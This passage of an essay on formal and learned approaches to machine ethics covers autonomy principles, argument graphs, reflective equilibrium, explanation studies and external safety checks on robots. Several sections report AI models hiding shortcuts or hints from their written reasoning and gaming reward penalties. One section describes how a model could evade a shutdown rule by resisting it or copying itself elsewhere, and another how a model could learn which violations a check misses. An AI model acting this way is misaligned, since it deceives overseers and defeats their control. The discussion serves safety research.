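| Autonomy | The plan is compatible with other people's ethical plans, unless they give informed consent | Someone pulls a pedestrian out of the path of a car | Whether she meant to cross only if no cars were coming |

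In the last example, the rescuer uses force but respects her autonomy, because their plans are compatible. Two plans are compatible if both actions could happen together, or if the reasons for them could never apply together. She plans to cross if no car is coming, and he plans to stop her because one is, so their plans meet the second condition. People's opinions matter in the traffic example too, but only as facts that affect the risk of an accident.

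The approach gives learned models a clear role and keeps popular prejudice from becoming a principle. It also leaves much to human judgement, including how to describe the reasons for an action. A thief could say that he steals only from this shop, on wet Tuesdays, when he can get away with it. So few people would meet these conditions that the shop would not add security, and the plan would pass the test. Kim and colleagues block this by requiring the reasons to be the most general ones that the agent takes as a justification. A person has such reasons even if he doesn't admit to them, but a robot has only the conditions in its rule, so a human must decide which of those are real reasons and which are there to pass the test.

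Read literally, the autonomy principle protects people's choices about their own lives only when they can reasonably think those choices are the best for everyone. This is because a plan that fails the utility principle is unethical, and interfering with an unethical plan does not count as violating autonomy. If the man who refuses the antibiotic cannot rationally believe that refusing produces at least as much total utility as taking the drug, his refusal is unethical. Respect for autonomy then does not protect his refusal, even though the Andersons' ethicist would have accepted it.

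Kim and colleagues could revise the principle, or decide that the ethicist was wrong. Most people would probably choose by thinking about the patient, which brings back the kind of intuition the approach was meant to avoid. Kim and colleagues say that they do not defend their three principles in the paper and that the list is not exhaustive. They also do not define a deductive system for their formulas, so a program could fill in the templates but not yet prove anything with them. They add that the part of a machine that makes ethical decisions would have to consist of explicit rules.

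### Letting the parties bring their own norms

With the Jiminy advisors, each interested party supplies its own norms, which may conflict, so the designer need not wait for a consensus. But someone has to decide who the parties are, and not all of them have moral authority. Liao and colleagues describe manufacturers as concerned with liability and with their image, and it is not obvious why a robot should give any moral weight to a company's wish to protect its image. A human also has to rank the values in the 2019 version, and supply the rules about which party takes priority in the version by Liao, Pardo and colleagues (2023).

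A moral theory might determine whose reasons count. *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (Marcos-Vidal, Abbo and Belpaeme, 2026) uses T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, which permits an action if it accords with principles that nobody could reasonably reject. The framework represents the reasons of everyone affected as arguments and evaluates them with ASPIC+, a standard argumentation system. Each person's values determine which reasons are morally relevant to begin with, whereas older value-based frameworks use a ranking of values to determine which attacks between arguments succeed. The manufacturer's image is therefore irrelevant unless it matters to someone the action affects. But the approach could fail a resident who has lived in institutions so long that she no longer cares about privacy, because her values would give her no grounds to object to a camera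 in her bathroom.

### Learning how much each reason weighs

Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit combine arguments with judged cases. In their model, facts give reasons for or against an action, and each reason has a default weight. Other facts can change this weight. An amplifier increases it, an attenuator reduces it and an undercutter cancels it. The permissible actions are those with the highest total.

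In their example, your mother has given you some cake and made you promise to eat it. Your hungry niece is looking at it, but she stole a toy from another child earlier today. Then your mother releases you from the promise, and you learn that your niece sincerely regrets the theft.

| Reason | Bears on | Default weight | Weight after the release and the regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| You promised | Eating it | 2 | 0 |
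| You would enjoy it | Eating it | 2 | 2 |
| She is hungry | Giving it to her | 3 | 3 |
| She would enjoy it | Giving it to her | 2 | 2 |
| She stole a toy | Giving it to her | −3 | −1 |

Eating the cake wins 4 to 2 at first, but giving it away wins 4 to 2 afterwards. The release alone would produce a tie at 2, and the regret alone would produce a tie at 4. GenEth's duties are all of one kind, so it cannot directly represent a fact that only changes how important another fact is.

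Experts draw the graph, showing which facts are reasons for what and which facts affect those reasons. They also judge some cases, and a genetic algorithm estimates the weights from their verdicts. The algorithm keeps ten candidate lists of weights and scores each by how many verdicts it reproduces. It then recombines some of the better lists, changes a few weights at random, and repeats the process 100 times.

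Alcaraz and colleagues tested the method on artificial cases with five possible actions each. With 50 considerations in the graph, the learned weights picked out exactly the permissible actions in 90 to 95% of new cases, depending on the formula for combining weights. Accuracy stayed above 90% even when 40% of the training cases had random answers. This is encouraging for anyone who has to learn from experts who disagree, because GenEth needs an ethicist to remove every contradiction first. But random errors tend to cancel out. If a third of the experts consistently cared more about autonomy than the rest, their verdicts would pull the weights in one direction, producing a compromise that perhaps none of the experts accepted.

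In the most telling test, the researchers used no learning and gave every consideration the same weight, and the graph alone still produced the right answer in 62 to 73% of cases. By their own figures, good weights added about 22 to 28 percentage points of accuracy, not the 30 to 40 they claim. At least for these random graphs, most of the accuracy came from the graph itself, which experts would have to supply. The test cannot show whether real moral judgements fit such a graph, because the program that produced the correct answers used the same graph as the learner.

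### Searching for a coherent view

All these methods treat something as fixed, whether verdicts, principles or a graph of reasons, but many philosophers think that nothing in ethics should be fixed. In the method of reflective equilibrium, a person starts with judgements about cases, looks for principles that fit them, and revises either the judgements or the principles until they agree. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, the mainstream view is that the person should start only with considered judgements, which are those people make when they are well informed and nothing is likely to distort their thinking.

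GenEth does part of this, since a contradiction can lead the ethicist to change a verdict. But if a one-clause principle fits 17 verdicts and fails on the eighteenth, GenEth adds a clause to fit it. Someone seeking equilibrium would also ask whether the eighteenth verdict was a mistake. In the antibiotic case, they could revise either Kim and colleagues' autonomy principle or the ethicist's verdict, without having to decide in advance which has authority.

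Beisbart, Betz and Brun, in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (2021), turned the method into a formal model. It represents an agent's commitments, and a theory meant to systematise them, as sets of sentences connected by arguments. The process adjusts the theory and the commitments in turn, and rates the results by how well the theory accounts for the commitments, how systematic it is, and how faithful the commitments remain to the original ones. A person has to set the relative importance of these three aims. The less faithfulness counts, the more easily initial judgements can be given up for a more systematic theory.

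Muntean (2024), in *Moral Coherentism in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that coherentism has advantages over other accounts of moral justification when machines learn ethics, and extends the idea to agreement across a population of artificial agents. *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (2025) describes the training of language models as a similar process of adjusting principles and considered judgements to fit each other, with examples chosen by people serving as the judgements.

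The usual objection to seeking coherence is that a set of views can be coherent and still terrible. The doctors of 1961 could have justified their silence about cancer with a coherent theory of protecting patients from distress. Patients' own views about being deceived were among the things that eventually counted against this silence, but a search for coherence can use those views only if someone includes them in the starting judgements.

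## Proofs, cases and explanations as grounds for trust

Once people have supplied a robot's moral content, they still need a reason to believe the robot will act on it. One such reason is assurance, which is evidence gathered before the robot starts work about how it will generally behave. Another is an explanation of a particular decision after the robot has made it. A hospital's safety officer mainly wants assurance, while a patient's daughter wants to know why the robot called the nurse last night.

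Baum and colleagues think that good principles are not enough to justify trust when a robot has incomplete information. Even a well-designed robot will sometimes do the wrong thing in that situation, and without an explanation nobody can tell whether the cause was bad luck, a malfunction or bad instructions. They cite the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which even experts found it very hard to understand how the cars' software behaved. They say explanations help investigators distinguish deliberate misconduct from a malfunction.

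### What people can check

Suppose a robot tells a nurse that a patient has refused his heart drug, when he said "not just now". If the robot acted on a proof, the nurse can read its premises: the patient refused, missing the dose would harm him, and the robot ought to notify someone when both are true. The steps are valid but the conclusion is wrong, so at least one premise must be false, and she has only three to check. This is a strength of proofs, but someone first has to notice that the conclusion is wrong.

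People can trace a decision to a clause of a principle, and the clause to judged cases. This can reveal that a clause is too broad. For example, the clause that lets the Andersons' car overrule a driver slightly over the speed limit came from a case in which the driver was far over it. A driver who saw that case could object that his own was different. He couldn't have learned this from the clause alone, because it requires only a gain of 1 on keeping to the limit. A full trace would also include the negative cases, since they show why each bound is not lower.

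An argument graph records which objections the program considered and what defeated them. The nurse could see that the graph contains no argument that the patient might only want a delay. She could add one, and the program would recompute the extensions. But a missing argument is easy to overlook, because nothing in the graph marks its absence.

| Form | What people can check | What can still be wrong |
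|---|---|---|
| Proof | Whether the conclusion follows from the code and the description of the world | The code or the description |
| Principle | Which clause applied, and which cases are behind it | The duty scores, the ethicists' verdicts, or the use of a clause far from its cases |
| Argument graph | What attacked the chosen action, and what defended it | A missing argument, a missing attack, or the ranking that broke a tie |

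Engineers can sometimes get assurance without a deontic logic. The eldercare robot's ten perceptions distinguish at most 1,024 situations, so comparing every pair of actions in all of them takes at most about 2.15 million comparisons of numbers, which an ordinary computer can finish in seconds. An engineer could prove this way that the robot never ranks charging first in any of the 1,024 situations where a patient has ignored a warning. However, the engineer would have to state the forbidden behaviour precisely enough for a computer to test, which means writing a small formal code. With 50 perceptions there would be more than a quadrillion combinations, and engineers would need a method that doesn't check them one at a time.

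### Whether the explanations help anyone

Defenders of deontic logic often cite the transparency of its reasoning, but Liao and colleagues say some people will always fail to see that transparency. They think argumentation may be more fruitful, and that people are more likely to trust a system that can argue formally for its actions. They do not test either prediction on users.

Their criticism applies less to the Rensselaer proposal than to a printed proof, because Bringsjord and colleagues wanted ordinary English explanations to accompany the proofs. The argumentation framework's output needs translation too. Its explanation of why the robot did not charge itself refers to an extension, an assumption, clause u7 and two lists of seven numbers, and few relatives would find this clearer than modus ponens. A fair test would compare English versions of the proof and the framework's explanation.

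In favour of justifications, Liao and colleagues cite *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice* (Ye and Johnson, 1995). Twenty practising auditors evaluated the conclusions of a simulated expert system, which offered traces of its steps, justifications for its reasoning and accounts of its overall strategy. The justifications changed the auditors' attitudes most. The study was small, and patients might react differently from professionals. Nor is it evidence for argumentation over deduction, because a designer can attach a justification to a premise in a proof as easily as to an argument in a graph.

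Other experiments have compared rules with cases. *An Evaluation of the Usefulness of Case-Based Explanation* (Cunningham, Doyle and Loughrey, 2003) tested a program that made predictions about people's blood alcohol levels, explaining some with a similar past case and others with a rule. Users rated the cases significantly higher. *Evaluating XAI* (van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues, 2021) tested both styles on advice for managing diabetes. Rules slightly improved people's understanding of the system, but both styles persuaded people to follow the advice even when it was wrong, and neither led to better decisions than no explanation. A robot's explanations should therefore be tested on whether they help people notice more of the robot's mistakes, which is a harder test than whether people like them.

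Rahwan, Madakkatel and colleagues (2010), in *Behavioral Experiments for Assessing the Abstract Argumentation Semantics of Reinstatement*, gave people an argument, then a counterargument, and then an argument that defeated the counterargument. People's confidence in the original conclusion fell after the counterargument and only partly recovered after its defeat. In Dung's framework, defeating the counterargument restores the original argument completely. A robot that raises an objection to its own choice and then answers it may therefore leave a listener less convinced than if it had never mentioned the objection, though that might be a good thing if the choice was doubtful.

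None of these four studies compared a deontic proof, a principle and an argument graph as explanations of the same robot's decision, although a designer choosing among the three would most want that comparison.

### Codes in plain prose

In 2006, machines could not work from rules in English, which was one reason to formalise a robot's code. Language models can, and the companies that build them write the models' codes of conduct in prose.

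Microsoft published one such draft in September 2026. The company intends the 37-page document to guide the development of its models from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, describes it as a constitution of sorts for future models (Reuters, 2026, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*). The draft forbids models to resist shutdown or hide their reasoning, according to Bishop (2026, *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*).

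Prose has clear advantages for this purpose. Employees, regulators and customers can all read the code and object to it. Prose can also use ideas that are hard to define, such as hiding one's reasoning. Competent readers of English easily understand some sentences that standard deontic logic cannot handle. For example, few people who read the four sentences about the surgeon Jones conclude that he ought to do everything.

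But English has no fixed rules of inference, so nobody can calculate what a 37-page code requires in a new case. For example, two careful readers, or two versions of the same model, could disagree about whether a model hides its reasoning if it gives a short summary because the user is in a hurry. The text also gives no evidence that a model will follow it, so engineers have to test whether it does.

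### How far the word "must" sways a model

In a deontic logic, the operator O means the same thing in every formula, but the English word "must" can express a duty ("you must keep your promise"), a guess ("you must be tired") or little more than advice ("you must try the soup").

Park, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Deontological Keyword Bias*, tested whether such words sway language models' judgements of obligation. They used 445 sentences about duties and 445 everyday sentences that they took to contain no obligation. They added "must", "ought to", "should" or "have to", and asked the models whether each sentence was deontic. GPT-4o answered yes for 2% of the everyday sentences without one of these words and for 98% with one. Across six models, the rate with such a word ranged from 54% to 98% and averaged about 85%. (The abstract gives a figure of over 90%, which only two of the six reached.)

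They also had people and GPT-4o rate the sentences from 0 (no obligation) to 5 (a clear obligation):

| Sentences | People, without such a word | People, with one | GPT-4o, without | GPT-4o, with one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About duties | 3.11 | 4.17 | 0.30 | 4.95 |
| Everyday | 1.90 | 3.33 | 0.10 | 4.90 |

The words also raised people's average rating of everyday sentences, but only by 1.43 points, compared with 4.80 for GPT-4o. The model's ratings without the words may be just as worrying. People often recognise a duty in sentences such as one about a father of two who updates his children's emergency contacts at school, even if nothing in the wording marks it. GPT-4o rated these sentences close to zero. A care robot with this weakness could miss a duty that the hospital's manual describes without a "must".

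The main question has a flaw, however. "You must take an umbrella" is deontic in the grammatical sense even if nobody has a duty to carry one, so a model that answers yes may have understood the sentence correctly. The same is true of "must not", which had about as strong an effect, because prohibitions are also deontic. When asked a stricter question, whether the sentence mandates compliance in all cases, GPT-4o and two other models answered yes for almost none of the everyday sentences, with or without "must". Some of the other models were still more likely to answer yes when one of the words was present.

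Park and colleagues then wrote 110 scenarios in which someone has an obligation but can no longer fulfil it, and asked whether the person still had to comply. The words made little difference in these scenarios, and their effect had no consistent direction. The models seem to rely on the words more when they label a sentence than when they reason about a situation.

Better prompts also reduced the effect. With four worked examples in the prompt, the average rate of yes answers for everyday sentences containing one of the words fell from 88% to 41%. Adding a request to reason lowered it to 28%, while the rate for sentences about duties stayed at about 95%. The experiments used only English, and the models are now old, so current ones may well do better. A company could check its own model by rewriting each "must" in its code as a plain description of the same duty and seeing whether the model's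 behavior changes.

### Reasons a model does not mention

The reasoning that a language model writes out before it answers may leave out what determined the answer, so it may not fully explain that answer. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) tested this by adding hints about the right answer to test questions and checking whether a model that used a hint mentioned it in its reasoning. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%.

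Training can make this worse. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The run was small and not part of any production model. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while talk of shortcuts in its reasoning fell by 61%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

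If the 26% rise reflects the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number the model didn't mention in its reasoning rose from about 11 to about 46. In a comparable run where the training process could not see the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty made the model mention them less. Punishing a model for the bad reasons it gives may therefore improve its stated reasons while making its conduct worse.

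The Andersons' agent can explain its choices more reliably. When clause u7 appears in its log, the agent did use that clause to rank one action above another. But a symbolic agent can also give the wrong reason if one program makes the choice and another explains it. For the robot that might unplug a resident's television, the sort ranks idling first, while the published argumentation framework supports unplugging the television. An explanation generated from the framework would therefore justify an action the robot did not take. The safest arrangement is to generate the explanation from the same calculation that made the choice.

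### Cheap proofs and wrong formulas

An old objection to logic-based robots is that proofs take too much expert work. This objection is much weaker now that AI systems write many machine-checked proofs, including proofs of hard theorems in research mathematics. People don't have to trust the system that wrote a proof, because a proof checker can check every line, and the core of a checker can be small enough for people to inspect. Checking a proof is also usually much faster than finding one, so a robot could carry proofs that a larger computer had prepared in advance. However, no prover can settle every question in a first-order deontic logic.

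Writing the right formula is still difficult. Take Microsoft's rule that a model must not resist shutdown. Let m be the model and s "the model shuts down when ordered". A natural translation is O¬[m]¬s, which means that the model ought not to see to it that it stays on. But in the usual logics of agency, [m]¬s is true only if the model stays on. So a model does not break the rule as written if it tries to block its shutdown and fails, or if it copies itself to another computer and then shuts down as ordered. Even a flawless proof that a model satisfies the formula would not rule out either behavior.

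The meaning of a symbol can cause similar trouble. Suppose a hospital wants a robot to notify someone whenever a patient refuses medication, and an engineer writes r → n, where r means "the robot has recorded a refusal". A robot that never records refusals satisfies this rule, and a prover could prove this in one line.

Fast proofs do help engineers find such mistakes. An engineer can use a prover to check whether a draft code is consistent, or whether it permits some terrible action, and can run hundreds of such checks overnight. A modern prover would find the contradiction in the code for the surgeon Jones almost instantly. But the engineer has to think of what to check, and a prover cannot determine whether a formula expresses what the hospital meant.

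Language models can translate the formulas back into English so that a nurse can compare them with the original rules. Using one model to write the formulas and another to translate them back would be wise, because a single model could misread "refusal" the same way both times. The nurse would then see her own words again and approve a faulty formula.

### A formal check outside the model

A formal representation can choose a robot's actions, or it can check a learned model's output before it reaches the motors. *Mechanical Conscience* (Batzorig, Ganbold and colleagues, 2026) reviews several designs that do such checking. Ronald Arkin's "ethical governor" for military robots blocks or changes lethal actions that fall outside the laws of war. Alan Winfield's "consequence engine" simulates the likely result of each action and uses the results to filter the actions. In reinforcement learning,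 a "shield" blocks or corrects any action that would break a specification in temporal logic.

The best argument for an outside check is that it requires neither access to the model's inner workings nor trust in its stated reasons. Suppose no robot may open the medicine cabinet without a nurse's code. The check needs only the command and the code, so the hospital can replace the model and keep the rule. Engineers can also prove things about a small checking program that they cannot prove about a large neural network.

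However, Batzorig and colleagues point out that a shield needs both a formal specification and a model of the environment. Many rules also depend on facts that only a learned model can supply. Enforcing the rule about refusals, for example, requires detecting whether the patient refused. If the check gets this information from the model that also chooses the actions, a single misheard sentence causes errors in both the choice of action and the check. A separate speech recogniser would help, though it might make the same mistake.

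Batzorig and colleagues also object that norms such as fairness and privacy resist strict logical rules. They propose a filter that makes gradual corrections. It looks for the action u that minimises

‖u − u₀‖² + ηΨ(u)

where u₀ is the action the model proposed, Ψ(u) is a weighted total of how badly u violates the norms, and η controls how strongly the filter intervenes. Suppose a robot should go no faster than 0.5 metres per second near patients, and the model proposes 1. If η times the weight of this norm is 0.6, then above the limit the filter minimises (u − 1)² + 0.6(u − 0.5), and the answer is u = 0.7. The robot slows down but still breaks the limit. It would obey only if the 0.6 were at least 1.

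A gradual correction like this may suit noise or politeness but would be a poor way to enforce a ban on restraining patients. Somebody also has to write a function that measures how badly an action violates privacy, which seems no easier than writing a rule about privacy.

Their stronger point is that checking one action at a time can miss problems that arise from several actions together. Each of twenty reminders in an hour might be permissible, but together they amount to harassment. A check can count reminders, but only if someone foresaw the problem.

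An outside check is therefore most convincing for a few strict rules about things that sensors can detect, such as maximum doses, locked doors and whether a human has given approval. Deontic logic suits such checks better than the Andersons' principle, which cannot reject all the available actions at once. Rules about kindness or tact still depend mostly on the model's own judgement.

Designers also have to decide whether to use the check in training. If every blocked action reduces the model's reward, the model may learn to comply, but it may also learn which violations the check misses, much as the model in Google's run learned not to mention its shortcuts. If the designers keep the check out of training, its alarms remain good evidence of what the model tends to do, but the model will keep proposing forbidden actions, and each one will interrupt the robot's work.
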